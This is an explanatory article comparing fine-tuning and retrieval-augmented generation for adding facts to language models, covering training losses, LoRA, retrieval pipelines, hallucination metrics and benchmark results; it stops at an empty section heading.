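# Training facts into a language model or retrieving them: effects on accuracy and hallucination in open-ended question answering

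## What is the difference between training facts into a model and retrieving them?

Knowledge injection means giving a trained language model facts that it lacked. Developers have two main ways to do this. They can train the model further on text that contains the facts, which stores them in its weights. Or they can leave the model unchanged, look up the facts when a question arrives, and add them to the prompt, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023) treat both as ways of using a body of relevant text to increase the share of factual questions a model answers correctly. They compare further training to studying a textbook before an exam, and RAG to taking the exam without having studied but with the book open.

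### Weights and the cutoff date

Given some text, a language model computes the probability that each token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary comes next. To write an answer, it picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. The model computes these probabilities using numbers called weights, or parameters. GPT-3, a model from 2020, has 175 billion of them. During pretraining, the long first stage of training, a program goes through an enormous amount of text, compares the model's prediction at each position with the token that actually follows, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable.

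A model learns facts during training because they help it predict text. For example, giving "Paris" a high probability after "The capital of France is" reduces its errors on many sentences. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, the trained model keeps no copies of the text, only the adjusted numbers. It may still be able to reproduce a sentence word for word, but *Physics of Language Models* (2023) distinguishes fitting the training sentences from being able to extract facts from them to answer questions. *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024) traces part of the problem to the training objective, which encourages the model to use any statistical pattern that predicts the next word. For example, the model can learn that two names often appear together, whatever the relation between them.

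Knowledge in the weights stops at a cutoff date, the date of the newest training text. Anthropic's specification page, *Claude Fable 5.1*, gives June 2026 as that model's cutoff and 1 September 2026 as its release date, so the model was already about two months behind at release. The gap grows for as long as a model is in use. Models can also lack information from before the cutoff. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, mention a client's files and a product catalogue, which no public training set would contain. Ovadia and colleagues note that a model can also fail to retain facts that appeared only rarely in its training text.

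### Facts as triplets

To compare the two methods, an experimenter has to know exactly which facts a model received. Many studies therefore write each fact as a triplet of subject, relation and object. Two invented triplets will serve as the example from here on:

- (Orrin Bridge, designed by, Mira Solt)
- (Mira Solt, born in, Tartu)

The bridge and its designer do not exist, so no pretraining text states these facts. A model that answers correctly was either given them later or guessed. With real facts, researchers have to check whether the model already knows them. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, tested six models on their biomedical and academic facts before any further training and found accuracies between 3.8 and 6.0 percent.

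A knowledge graph is a large set of triplets that share entities. *LSP-RAG* (2026) defines it as a set of entities, a set of relations, and a set of triplets (h, r, t) in which h and t are entities and r is a relation. Mira Solt is the object of the first triplet above and the subject of the second, so the graph contains a path from the bridge to Tartu. An ordinary table is also easy to convert into triplets, because the row gives the subject, the column heading gives the relation, and the cell gives the object. Some facts, such as marriages, are hard to fit into one triplet. A marriage has a place and a date as well as two spouses, and Agarwal, Ge and colleagues (2020) had to add extra triplets for such details in *Knowledge Graph Based Synthetic Corpus Generation for Knowledge-Enhanced Language Model Pre-training*.

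A language model takes text as input, so someone has to write the triplets out as text. The first Orrin Bridge fact can be written in at least four ways.

| Form | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Marked string | Orrin Bridge, designed by, Mira Solt, with a marker before each part | Training |
| Sentence | "The Orrin Bridge was designed by Mira Solt." | Training, or a document to retrieve |
| Question and answer pair | "Who designed the Orrin Bridge?", with the answer "Mira Solt" | Training |
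| Prompt line | (Orrin Bridge, designed by, Mira Solt) | Retrieval |

In *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024) trained models from scratch on only the marked strings. They then supplied a subject and relation, and the model completed the object. Because they knew every string in the training data, they could check each completion against it.

Sentences look more like ordinary text than triplets do, but converting triplets into sentences can introduce errors. Agarwal and colleagues trained a language model to convert the English part of Wikidata, a public knowledge graph, from about 45 million triplets into about 18 million sentences. Given only the birth and death dates of Neff Maiava, an American Samoan wrestler, an early version of the converter added that he was an Albanian actor. Further training on cleaner examples reduced such errors. They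 matter because next-token training does not distinguish false sentences from true ones.

When a fact is given as a subject, relation and object, the subject and relation can be turned into a question, with the object as its answer. When facts come as documents, a language model can write the question and answer pairs. In *Fine Tuning vs. Retrieval Augmented Generation for Less Popular Knowledge*, Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2024) prompted a model to pick out phrases that were likely answers and write a question for each.

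The prompt form is the simplest. Baek, Aji and Saffari (2023), in *Knowledge-Augmented Language Model Prompting for Zero-Shot Knowledge Graph Question Answering*, start with a sentence that introduces the triplets as facts useful for the question, then list them one per line with their brackets. *Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge* (2026) uses much the same prompt template.

### Training the facts in

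Continued pretraining takes a finished model and resumes next-token training, now on raw text about the new facts. (Some papers call this unsupervised fine-tuning.) Training lowers a quantity called the loss, which Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, write as

`L = −Σ log p(x_t | x_<t)`

Here x_t is the token at position t, x_<t is all the text before it, and the sum runs over every position. If the training text is "The Orrin Bridge was designed by Mira Solt" and the model gives "Mira" a probability of 1 in 10,000 after "by", that position adds −log(0.0001), or about 9.2, to the loss. The training program calculates how the loss would change if each weight moved a little, then moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets the size of the step. If the probability of "Mira" has risen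 to 0.9 after several passes, the position adds only about 0.1.

Once a model can reproduce the sentence that states a fact, the loss on that sentence is too small to drive further changes, whether or not the model can use the fact. Dai and colleagues give this as a reason why training can stall. Training can also change the model too much. Ovadia and colleagues note that continued pretraining usually needs a much lower learning rate than the original pretraining, to avoid catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier knowledge through later training.

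Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses question and answer pairs and counts the loss on the answer alone:

`L = −Σ log p(y_t | x, y_<t)`

with x the question and y the answer. For the pair "Where was Mira Solt born?" and "Tartu", training raises the probability of "Tartu" after the question and ignores how well the model predicts the question itself.

The term SFT covers different kinds of training, which can confuse comparisons. Developers also use SFT to teach a model to follow instructions, and Ovadia and colleagues stress that such training does not necessarily add knowledge. Yang and colleagues use the term for training a model to choose among four or eight given options through an added output layer, so their fine-tuned model never has to write an answer. Dai and colleagues' use of the term is closer to what most readers would expect. In the example, they would train the model on "Who designed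 the Orrin Bridge?" and "Where was Mira Solt born?", and hold back "Where was the designer of the Orrin Bridge born?" for the test.

The choice of loss leaves open which weights should move. Full fine-tuning updates all of them. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition. A model stores most of its weights in large matrices. For one such matrix W₀, with d rows and k columns, LoRA computes

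`W = W₀ + BA`

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and the rank r is very small. B starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as before. For a square matrix with 12,288 rows, the width of GPT-3, full fine-tuning changes about 151 million numbers. LoRA with r = 4 trains 98,304. The saving over the whole model is larger still, because Hu and colleagues applied LoRA to only some of the matrices. They reduced the file that stores the result of training from 350 GB to 35 MB, and the memory needed for training from 1.2 TB to 350 GB. After training, one can add BA into W₀, so the model runs no slower than the original.

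Either loss can be used with either choice of weights. Yang and colleagues used LoRA for both continued pretraining and SFT. Hu and colleagues found that LoRA matched or outperformed full fine-tuning, but they tested it on tasks such as classifying sentences and summarizing dialogues, which mostly draw on knowledge the model already has. We can't assume the same result for new facts without testing it. Dai and colleagues found that models memorized new facts substantially faster with full fine-tuning than with LoRA, but this did not consistently help the models use those facts.

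### Retrieving the facts

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, introduced the term RAG. They distinguished a model's parametric memory, its weights, from a non-parametric memory, a searchable store of text. Their store was a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018, cut into 21 million chunks of 100 words. The basic pipeline has five steps:

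1. Split the documents into chunks. One chunk might describe the Orrin Bridge and another the life of Mira Solt.
2. Embed each chunk. A second, smaller model turns the chunk into a vector, a list of numbers, such that texts on similar subjects get similar vectors. The system stores these vectors in an index.
3. When a question arrives, embed it in the same way and find the k chunks whose vectors are most similar to it, usually by dot product. "Who designed the Orrin Bridge?" should bring up the chunk about the bridge.
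4. Place these chunks before the question in the prompt.
5. Let the language model generate an answer from the combined text.

The first two steps happen once, before the system receives any questions. Working systems add refinements. Yang and colleagues, for example, split articles into chunks of 1,000 tokens, overlapping by 300, so that a passage cut off at the end of one chunk might appear whole in the next. They retrieved the top 20 chunks, rescored them with a slower, more accurate model, and put the best four in the prompt.

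The system that Lewis and colleagues built differed from this recipe in two respects. It did not put all the chunks into one prompt. In one version, the generator scored an answer y to the question x separately with each retrieved chunk z, and the system added up the results, weighting each by the probability that the retriever gave to the chunk:

`p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)`

They also trained the generator and the part of the retriever that embeds questions, using question-answer pairs. Most later systems leave the language model frozen, so RAG now usually means the method that needs no training. One can also combine the two approaches by fine-tuning a model and giving it documents.

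BM25, an older search method, ranks chunks by the words they share with the question instead of using embeddings. In tests by Lewis and colleagues, embeddings did better on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, with 44.0 percent of answers exactly right against 31.8 percent with BM25. BM25 did best on a fact-checking task, perhaps because the claims in that task are full of names.

When the store is a knowledge graph, the system can start from the names in the question. Baek and colleagues find the matching entity in the graph, collect the triplets attached to it, and keep those most similar to the question. The last step is necessary because there may be far too many triplets. For 27 percent of the questions in one of their test sets, the entities had more than 1,000. This method easily finds the designer of the Orrin Bridge. It does less well on "Where was the designer of the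 Orrin Bridge born?", because the triplet about Tartu is attached to Mira Solt, whom the question does not name. A search over chunks can miss the biography for a similar reason.

A system could avoid this problem by searching again once it has the designer's name. Tang and colleagues distinguish fixed pipelines, in which the developer sets the steps in advance, from agents, in which the model decides whether to search, what to search for and how often. Much of the recent work they review uses agents, but several of the comparisons between training and retrieval, including those by Ovadia and colleagues and Yang and colleagues, used fixed pipelines.

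A model that uses retrieval can still draw on the knowledge in its weights. Lewis and colleagues' system correctly answered 11.8 percent of the Natural Questions for which none of the retrieved chunks contained the right answer. The two methods still differ greatly in practice. Training requires access to the weights, which the owner of a closed model may not give, and the work is done before the first question. Retrieval adds a search and a longer prompt to every question, but readers can check the retrieved passage.

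The two methods differ most when a fact changes. Lewis and colleagues listed 82 political offices whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked their system who held each one. It named 70 percent of the 2016 leaders correctly when it retrieved from the 2016 Wikipedia, and 68 percent of the 2018 leaders when it retrieved from the 2018 version. With the wrong year's version, accuracy fell to 12 percent for the 2016 leaders and 4 percent for the 2018 leaders. The weights stayed the same, so replacing the documents was enough to change most of the answers, although nearly a third were wrong even with the right documents. If a historian showed that someone else had designed the Orrin Bridge, the owner of a RAG system would correct one document, while the owner of a fine-tuned model would have to train it again.

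## How are accuracy and hallucination measured?

Suppose a model has been given the fact that Mira Solt designed the Orrin Bridge, and someone asks it who designed the bridge. It might reply "Solt", "The designer was Mira Solt", "Probably Mira Solt or Jonas Brandt", or "I don't know". Researchers need a rule for grading each reply and another for combining the grades into a score. Both rules affect how training and retrieval compare, especially when one method makes a model more likely to abstain (decline to answer).

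### Grading one answer

Exact match counts an answer as correct only if it is identical to the reference answer, usually ignoring capitalization, punctuation and articles. It rarely accepts a wrong answer, but it rejects "The designer was Mira Solt" when the reference answer is "Mira Solt". It therefore undercounts correct answers from chat models, which often reply in full sentences.

Substring match is more lenient and accepts any reply that contains the reference answer. Soudani and colleagues used this rule and describe two ways it fails. It rejects "Nathanson" when the reference is "Jeff Nathanson", because the full name doesn't occur in the reply. It also accepts a list of names if the right one is among them, so "Probably Mira Solt or Jonas Brandt" would pass. The second error is serious in a study of hallucination because a model can be marked correct by listing several guesses.

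Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Precision is the share of words in the reply that also occur in the reference, recall is the share of reference words that occur in the reply, and

`F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)`

"Nathanson" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/2, so it scores 0.67. But some false answers score just as well. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) includes a question about the birth date of the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim, June 24, 1896. The reply "June 24, 1869" gets two of the three words right, so it also scores 0.67.

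Another language model can instead grade the reply by comparing its meaning with that of the reference. This handles surnames and full sentences well but introduces other errors. To find them, Haas and colleagues had a model grade each reply ten times, then read the replies on which its grades disagreed most. The grading prompt at the time required numbers to be right to the last significant figure, so the grader marked 2,111,532 visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018 as wrong because the reference was 2,111,578. It also graded vague refusals inconsistently. When asked how many years a television character had worked in his department, one model replied that the show gave no exact number but that he had been there a very long time. The grades varied on whether this counted as an attempt to answer.

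The revised prompt gives an acceptable range for each number. It also counts a list of guesses as "not attempted" unless the model settles on one, so a model can't get credit just by listing possible answers, as it can under substring match.

### Counting wrong answers and refusals

If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, answers 30 incorrectly and declines 10, its accuracy is 60 percent. It answers 30 percent of all the questions incorrectly, but 33 percent of the 90 it attempted.

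Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so a model scores best by always guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that hallucinations persist partly because developers optimize models for tests of this kind. They asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists two widely cited tests, MMLU-Pro and GPQA, among those that give no credit for expressing uncertainty.

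Several open-ended benchmarks do record refusals separately. SimpleQA Verified has 1,000 questions, which Haas and colleagues selected from the 4,326 in OpenAI's SimpleQA of 2024. Its main score is also called F1, confusingly, but has nothing to do with shared words. It is the harmonic mean of accuracy over all questions and accuracy over attempted questions. With c correct answers, N questions and A attempts, this works out as

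`F1 = 2c / (N + A)`

The example model's F1 is 120/190, or 63 percent. Under this formula, one more guess raises the expected score if its chance of being right is more than half the current F1, here about 32 percent. A model can therefore gain from guesses that are more likely to be wrong than right.

The penalty is stiffer in the benchmark that Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced. They subtract a point for each wrong answer:

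`Index = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions`

A guess is now worth p − (1 − p) points on average, so guessing raises the expected score only if p is above one half. The prompt also tells the model to answer only when confident. The grader has a fourth label, "partially correct", for replies such as "25" when the reference is 24.8. Jackson and colleagues separately report a hallucination rate, defined as wrong answers divided by all answers that were not fully correct, including refusals. For the example model that is 30 out of 40, or 75 percent. Depending on the definition, the same hundred replies can give a hallucination rate of 30, 33 or 75 percent.

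In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) describe a suite with separate tests for closed-book questions, questions with a search tool, answers based on a supplied document, and questions about images. For the closed-book and search tests, they report accuracy, the share of questions declined, and accuracy on the questions attempted. The overall ranking still uses plain accuracy, and they acknowledge that guessing is the best strategy under that measure.

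The developer could make the example model more cautious, so that it declines the 30 further questions it is least sure about. It would have got 20 of those wrong and 10 right. If the developer instead forbade refusals, the model would have to make 10 extra guesses and might get 2 of them right.

| Measure | No refusals | Original | More cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right / wrong / declined | 62 / 38 / 0 | 60 / 30 / 10 | 50 / 10 / 40 |
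| Accuracy | 62% | 60% | 50% |
| Wrong, of all questions | 38% | 30% | 10% |
| Wrong, of those attempted | 38% | 33% | 17% |
| SimpleQA F1 | 62% | 63% | 63% |
| Omniscience Index | 24 | 30 | 40 |
| Wrong, of all not correct | 100% | 75% | 20% |

The cautious version has learned nothing new, but it gives a third as many false answers as the original, which never declines to answer. It also answers fewer questions correctly, so its accuracy is lower. It scores higher on the Omniscience Index, and the two versions have nearly the same F1 score.

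Real models also differ in how often they decline to answer. On the closed-book FACTS test, OpenAI's o3 declined 1.9 percent of questions and GPT-5 declined 13.3 percent. Cheng and colleagues found o3 slightly more accurate overall, at 57.0 against 55.7 percent, but GPT-5 was more accurate on the questions it attempted, at 64.3 against 58.2 percent. These figures imply that o3 gave wrong answers to about 41 percent of all questions and GPT-5 to about 31 percent. Attempt rates differed more on SimpleQA Verified, where Claude Opus 4 attempted only 35.5 percent of the questions and GPT-5 attempted 94.6 percent, although their accuracy on attempted questions was almost the same, at 54.1 and 53.8 percent.

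Those are different models and may also differ in what they know. Hron and colleagues offer a cleaner comparison because they changed only how a model picked its words. Their largest, longest-trained model gave false objects for about 5 percent of the triplets in its training data. Setting the temperature, which controls the randomness of word choice, to zero reduced this to about 1.5 percent. But at that setting the model produced fewer of the correct objects when a subject and relation had several, as with an article with more than one author. They point out that a model can easily hallucinate less by making fewer claims.

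Penalizing wrong answers does not fully solve the problem. A model that declined every question would score zero on the Omniscience Index, which would have put it fourth of the 36 models in the original test. Scores have since risen. The best of those 36 models scored 4.8, while the leading model on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 revision, scores 54 even though the revision drops questions that had become too easy. Which model leads still depends on the measure. As of November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, Claude Fable 5.1 the highest accuracy and Gemini 4 Argon the lowest hallucination rate.

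A study that compares training with retrieval should therefore report right answers, wrong answers and refusals. Shen, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *FactNet*, do this in a small test of what models know. FactNet links 1.7 billion statements in Wikidata to passages in Wikipedia. They turned 2,000 of its facts into questions and labelled each reply correct, hallucinated (factually wrong) or refused. The models, GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5-72B, both date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. In English, GPT-4o hallucinated on 22.4 percent of questions and Qwen on 27.8 percent, and both refused fewer than 3 percent. Of the questions GPT-4o did not answer correctly, it therefore gave false answers to at least 88 percent, which is its hallucination rate by the definition that Jackson and colleagues use.

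### Correct answers and faithful answers

So far, "hallucination" has meant any false answer stated as fact. Hron and colleagues define it differently, calling an object hallucinated if it never appears with that subject and relation in the training data. The two definitions give different results when the data contain errors. Suppose the training text wrongly gave Riga as Mira Solt's birthplace. By Hron and colleagues' definition, the false answer "Riga" would not be a hallucination, but the correct answer "Tartu" would be. Kalai and colleagues note that if the training data are all true, a false answer cannot be grounded in them, so it is a hallucination under either definition. *HalluLens* (2025) makes a related distinction by describing SimpleQA as a test of factuality, where the standard is absolute fact.

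A useful measure of the damage from training is the number of questions that the model answered correctly before training but answers wrongly afterward. This count excludes facts the model had never learned, so it can't be compared with an ordinary error rate.

Retrieval adds another standard, faithfulness, which is whether the retrieved text supports the answer. A faithful answer can be wrong, as when a system finds an outdated page and names the previous holder of an office. If the system ignores that page and names the current holder from memory, its answer is correct but unfaithful. Kalai and colleagues mention a common distinction between intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the prompt, and extrinsic ones, which contradict the training data or the outside world. Faithfulness requires more than avoiding intrinsic hallucinations, because a claim can lack support in the retrieved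 text without contradicting it.

The document-based FACTS test measures faithfulness. Each prompt contains a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request, and an instruction to use only that document. Two models act as judges, and a reply fails if even one of its factual claims lacks support. The judges also fail replies that don't address the request, because a vague reply could otherwise pass easily. For example, almost any annual report would support "The company faced challenges", but that doesn't tell a user why revenue fell. Abstention creates the same problem in short-answer tests, where a model can avoid errors by not answering.

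Faithfulness is hard to judge in long replies, so small differences in faithfulness scores warrant some caution. Cheng and colleagues compared their two judges with human ratings of 320 replies and found agreement of 76 and 72 percent. Since people had rated about 79 percent of the replies as grounded, a judge that rated every reply as grounded would have agreed with them more often while catching no errors. Cheng and colleagues therefore chose judges by a measure that gives equal weight to grounded and ungrounded replies.

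### Why multiple-choice scores are not enough

Ovadia et al. and Yang et al. both compared training and retrieval using multiple-choice questions. These are easy to grade, but a model's score on them can differ a lot from its accuracy when it writes its own answers.

One reason is that guessing has a floor. The multiple-choice tests in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* offer four or ten options, so blind guessing earns 25 or 10 percent. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses blindly among m options on the rest, it scores

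`score = k + (1 − k) / m`

A model that can answer only 47 percent of four-option questions will score about 60 percent if it guesses at random on the rest. Random guessing adds almost nothing to the score on open-ended questions. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a birthday, for which there are 364 wrong dates for each right one.

The formula makes the test look more reliable than it is, because it assumes blind guessing. When the right answer is listed, a model can often find it by eliminating the others. For example, a model that has no information about Mira Solt might be asked whether she was born in Tartu, Lima, Osaka or Nairobi. It might correctly choose Tartu because her name looks European, but write "Prague" if it had to supply a city itself.

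Multiple-choice tests rarely offer "I don't know" as an option. They can show whether a method raises the number of right choices, but not whether a model would have invented an answer or declined. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced SimpleQA, a set of short open questions, does not settle whether models that improve on short answers also improve on long ones.

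### Checking what the model already knew

A model that answers correctly after training or retrieval may have already known the fact. To measure what the method added, researchers need to test the original model on the same questions as a baseline, with no further training and no documents.

A model may answer many test questions correctly before any fine-tuning and without documents. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, for example, answered 32.5 percent of the questions in PopQA and 61.9 percent of those in WitQA, two of the question sets that Soudani and colleagues used. If it later scored 80 percent on WitQA, it would have gained only 18 points. The models that Dai and colleagues tested could correctly answer questions about very few of the facts beforehand, so almost any later success must come from the training. Subtracting the score before training from the later score gives only the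 net change, since a method can add some right answers and lose others. Comparing the answers question by question shows both the gains and the losses. A scheme called SLiCK goes further by sorting facts by how reliably the original model answers questions about them.

Tests of search also need a baseline with search turned off. While building the FACTS search test, Cheng and colleagues tried one group of two-step questions on the Gemini models then available. Accuracy was 30 percent with search off and 38 percent with it on. Without the first number, one might have credited search with all 38 points. They later removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching. This makes the test harder, but other models may still be able to answer some of the remaining questions without searching because their training data and cutoff dates differ, so each model needs its own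 baseline.

In fact-checking, the equivalent test shows the model a claim without evidence. Shen and colleagues found that a system tested this way chose correctly among "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information" 38.1 percent of the time, compared with 70.1 percent for a system with a good retriever. They also kept passages about the test facts out of the training material. In a separate task, predicting missing objects in a knowledge graph, they hid text that revealed the answer. When they stopped hiding it, one model's ranking score rose from 0.298 to 0.351, although the model was no better at prediction.

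Published test questions can also leak into pretraining data, so benchmark makers keep some questions private. Artificial Analysis compared net scores on its public and private questions across 86 models and found that the public scores were only 0.2 points lower on average. If the models had memorized the public questions, one would expect the public scores to be higher.

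## Which method gives more correct answers on the same documents?

Retrieval gave more correct answers than training when Ovadia and colleagues tested both on the same documents in 2023, using three open models of 7 billion parameters (Mistral, Llama 2 and Orca 2). The margin was wide on new facts. But they used a weak form of training, and later work with better training has come much closer to retrieval.

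### Training on raw text

Ovadia and colleagues split Wikipedia articles into chunks and continued pretraining the models on them for up to five passes. For RAG, they put up to five chunks in the prompt. For each multiple-choice question, they appended each option to the question and took the most probable one as the answer, so the models did not generate any text.

Some questions came from the anatomy, astronomy, biology, chemistry and prehistory sections of MMLU, a widely used exam-style test. The models had probably seen much of this material in pretraining. RAG beat training in 28 of 30 comparisons, though often by only a few points. Mistral, for example, scored 75.0 percent on prehistory with RAG and 71.9 percent after training. The RAG scores are slightly inflated because the main results use whichever number of retrieved chunks worked best for each model and subject.

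The other test had 910 questions about events in the United States between August and November 2023, after the models' cutoff dates. GPT-4 wrote the questions from the Wikipedia chunks, and people checked them. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

| Method | Mistral | Llama 2 | Orca 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.1 | 35.3 | 45.6 |
| Training | 50.4 | 21.9 | 51.1 |
| Training with ten paraphrases | 58.8 | 39.2 | 56.6 |
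| RAG | 87.5 | 58.5 | 87.6 |
| Training and RAG | 81.0 | 32.6 | 82.0 |
| Training with ten paraphrases and RAG | 83.0 | 52.0 | 82.6 |

The original models scored above the 25 percent expected from blind guessing, partly because they could reason from what they already knew. Training added 2 points to Mistral's score, while RAG added 39. Llama 2's score fell below the guessing rate after training. Training helped more when GPT-4 had reworded each chunk ten times, but Mistral still scored 29 points lower than it did with RAG. All three models did worse with training and RAG together than with RAG alone. Soudani and colleagues also found that RAG did better than fine-tuning, especially on less popular subjects.

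The design of the events test helped retrieval. GPT-4 wrote each question from a single chunk, so one chunk always contained the answer. Training was at a disadvantage because the models were trained on raw text but not on answering questions about it. Ovadia and colleagues acknowledge that supervised training might have improved the results.

### Training on questions and answers

Rakotonirina, Hardalov and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should a Document Live*, gave training a much better chance. Their main model was Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They prepared the training data in two steps:

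1. A larger model, GPT-OSS 120B, receives part of a document and writes 20 varied questions or requests about it. For a page on the Orrin Bridge, these might ask who designed it, or for a summary of its history.
2. Qwen3-8B answers each one with the same text in its prompt. The program saves the answer and the probabilities that the model gave to possible next tokens.

This produced 40,000 examples for each collection of documents. Training then used distillation, in which a "student" model learns to reproduce the probabilities of a "teacher". Here both are Qwen3-8B, but only the teacher has the document in its prompt. The loss is

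`L = Σ D_KL( p_teacher(· | document, x_<i) ‖ p_student(· | x_<i) )`

where x_<i is the question and the answer so far. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's and is zero when they are equal. Ordinary SFT only raises the probability of the token that appears in the answer. With distillation, if the teacher gives "Mira" a probability of 0.9 and "The" a probability of 0.08, the student learns both numbers. In a direct comparison using LoRA, distillation scored 64.6 on average and ordinary next-token training on the same answers scored 60.9.

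Rakotonirina and colleagues trained a separate LoRA adapter (a small set of added weights) for each document. In their first test, they always loaded the adapter for the document that held the answer, and compared this with putting that whole document in the prompt. Always loading the right adapter is the training equivalent of oracle retrieval, in which the system always has the right document.

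The test used five document collections. LongHealth, with 20 fictional patient records, and QuALITY, with 115 stories and articles, use multiple-choice questions. In the other three, the model has to write its own answers. QASPER has 407 research papers, FinQA has 380 excerpts from company earnings reports, and TechQA has 496 technical support notes. The table also includes Cartridges and Compaction, two ways of storing a processed document.

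| Method | LongHealth | QuALITY | QASPER | FinQA | TechQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No document | 37.5 | 43.6 | 19.2 | 2.9 | 21.1 | 24.9 |
| Document in prompt | 87.4 | 82.5 | 56.7 | 66.8 | 74.7 | 73.6 |
| LoRA | 75.3 | 73.7 | 50.3 | 49.0 | 74.3 | 64.5 |
| Full fine-tuning | 69.0 | 72.8 | 39.8 | 41.6 | 76.0 | 59.8 |
| Cartridges | 81.1 | 78.6 | 54.9 | 62.7 | 75.8 | 70.6 |
| Compaction | 87.7 | 82.1 | 54.8 | 66.4 | 76.0 | 73.4 |

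The overall averages mix multiple-choice questions with open ones and combine different measures: token F1 for QASPER, the correctness of the result from a formula the model writes for FinQA, and a judge model's grades for TechQA. Without a document, Qwen averaged about 41 on the two multiple-choice sets and 14 on the other three. LoRA raised these averages to 74.5 and 57.9. Putting the document in the prompt raised them to 85.0 and 66.1, about 10 and 8 points higher than LoRA.

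The averages for the open questions combine very different results on FinQA and TechQA. LoRA trailed the prompt by nearly 18 points on FinQA, where the model needs exact figures from tables, but by less than half a point on TechQA. Training seems to have stored the general content of a support note better than the individual numbers in a financial report.

Full fine-tuning did especially badly on QASPER and FinQA. Missing facts may not be the only cause, because both measures penalize badly formatted answers, and Rakotonirina and colleagues link the low scores to catastrophic forgetting. On TechQA, where the judge ignores differences in phrasing, full fine-tuning did as well as any other method.

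This is a far better result for training than the one in 2023. In that year's events test, training Mistral on paraphrases achieved about 27 percent of RAG's improvement. Here LoRA achieved about 81 percent of the improvement from putting the document in the prompt. The models and questions differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of training's earlier deficit came from how Ovadia and colleagues trained. Some of the gap remains even with better training: with a second model, Gemma-3-12B, LoRA scored 50.8 on average, compared with 68.9 with the document in the prompt.

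These scores say little about hallucination. The TechQA judge, for instance, normally marks both a refusal and a false answer as incorrect.

### Storing a document as a cache

Storing the facts in the weights may itself cause part of the gap. Cartridges help test this because Rakotonirina and colleagues trained them on the same examples and with the same loss as LoRA, but did not change the model's weights.

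When a model processes a prompt, each layer computes two vectors for every token, a key and a value. To process a later token, the layer computes a third vector, a query, and compares it with the earlier keys. It then averages the values, giving more weight to those whose keys best match the query. This is called attention. The model keeps the keys and values in memory, in the KV cache, so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token.

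A Cartridge is a trained KV cache for a document, shorter than the document's full cache. It starts as the real cache for the opening of the document, and training then adjusts the keys and values until the model answers much as it would with the full text. When a question arrives, the system loads the Cartridge in front of it. The facts are stored in trained numbers, as with LoRA, but the model accesses them through attention, as it would with text in a prompt.

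Compaction, which Zweiger, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Fast KV Compaction via Attention Matching*, introduced, shortens the cache without this training. Leaving out a scaling constant, the attention output for a query q is

`output(q) = Σ exp(q·k_j) v_j / Σ exp(q·k_j)`

where k_j and v_j are the key and value of token j. The method looks for a smaller set of keys and values that gives nearly the same output:

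1. Run the model on the document, for example while it repeats the text, and collect the queries it produces.
2. Keep the keys that matter most for these queries.
3. Give each remaining key an extra weight, so that the sum in the denominator stays close to its original value. Otherwise the shortened document would receive too little attention compared with the question.
4. Solve for new values that best reproduce the original outputs. This is an ordinary least-squares problem, the same kind as fitting a line to data.

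Zweiger and colleagues report that this takes seconds to minutes, while training a Cartridge for one long text can take several GPU-hours.

In the main comparison, compaction and Cartridges both cut the cache to half its original length. Compaction was almost as accurate as putting the document in the prompt, as expected from a close approximation of it. Cartridges beat LoRA by 6 points on average, and stayed ahead on all five collections when Rakotonirina and colleagues gave the two methods equal storage. For Qwen, the same training worked better when it changed a cache than when it changed the weights.

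The result did not carry over to Gemma, where Cartridges averaged only 37.3, well below LoRA. Rakotonirina and colleagues attribute this to forgetting. With a Cartridge loaded, Gemma's score on a school mathematics test fell from 88.7 to 36.1. Qwen's scores fell less, by about 6 percent on average across tests of mathematics, coding, instruction following and general knowledge. LoRA and Compaction left Qwen's scores on these tests almost unchanged, while full fine-tuning lowered them sharply.

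Heavier compression also hurt Compaction more than Cartridges on LongHealth. When Rakotonirina and colleagues shortened the caches a hundredfold, Cartridges fell from 81.1 to 77.3 and Compaction fell from 87.7 to 46.5. Financial tables were hard for both methods. At twentyfold compression, Compaction scored 19.3 on FinQA. In *Cartridges at Scale* (Hardalov, Iglesias and de Gispert, 2026), Cartridges scored 45.0 at the same compression, down from 62.7.

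### Using several documents at once

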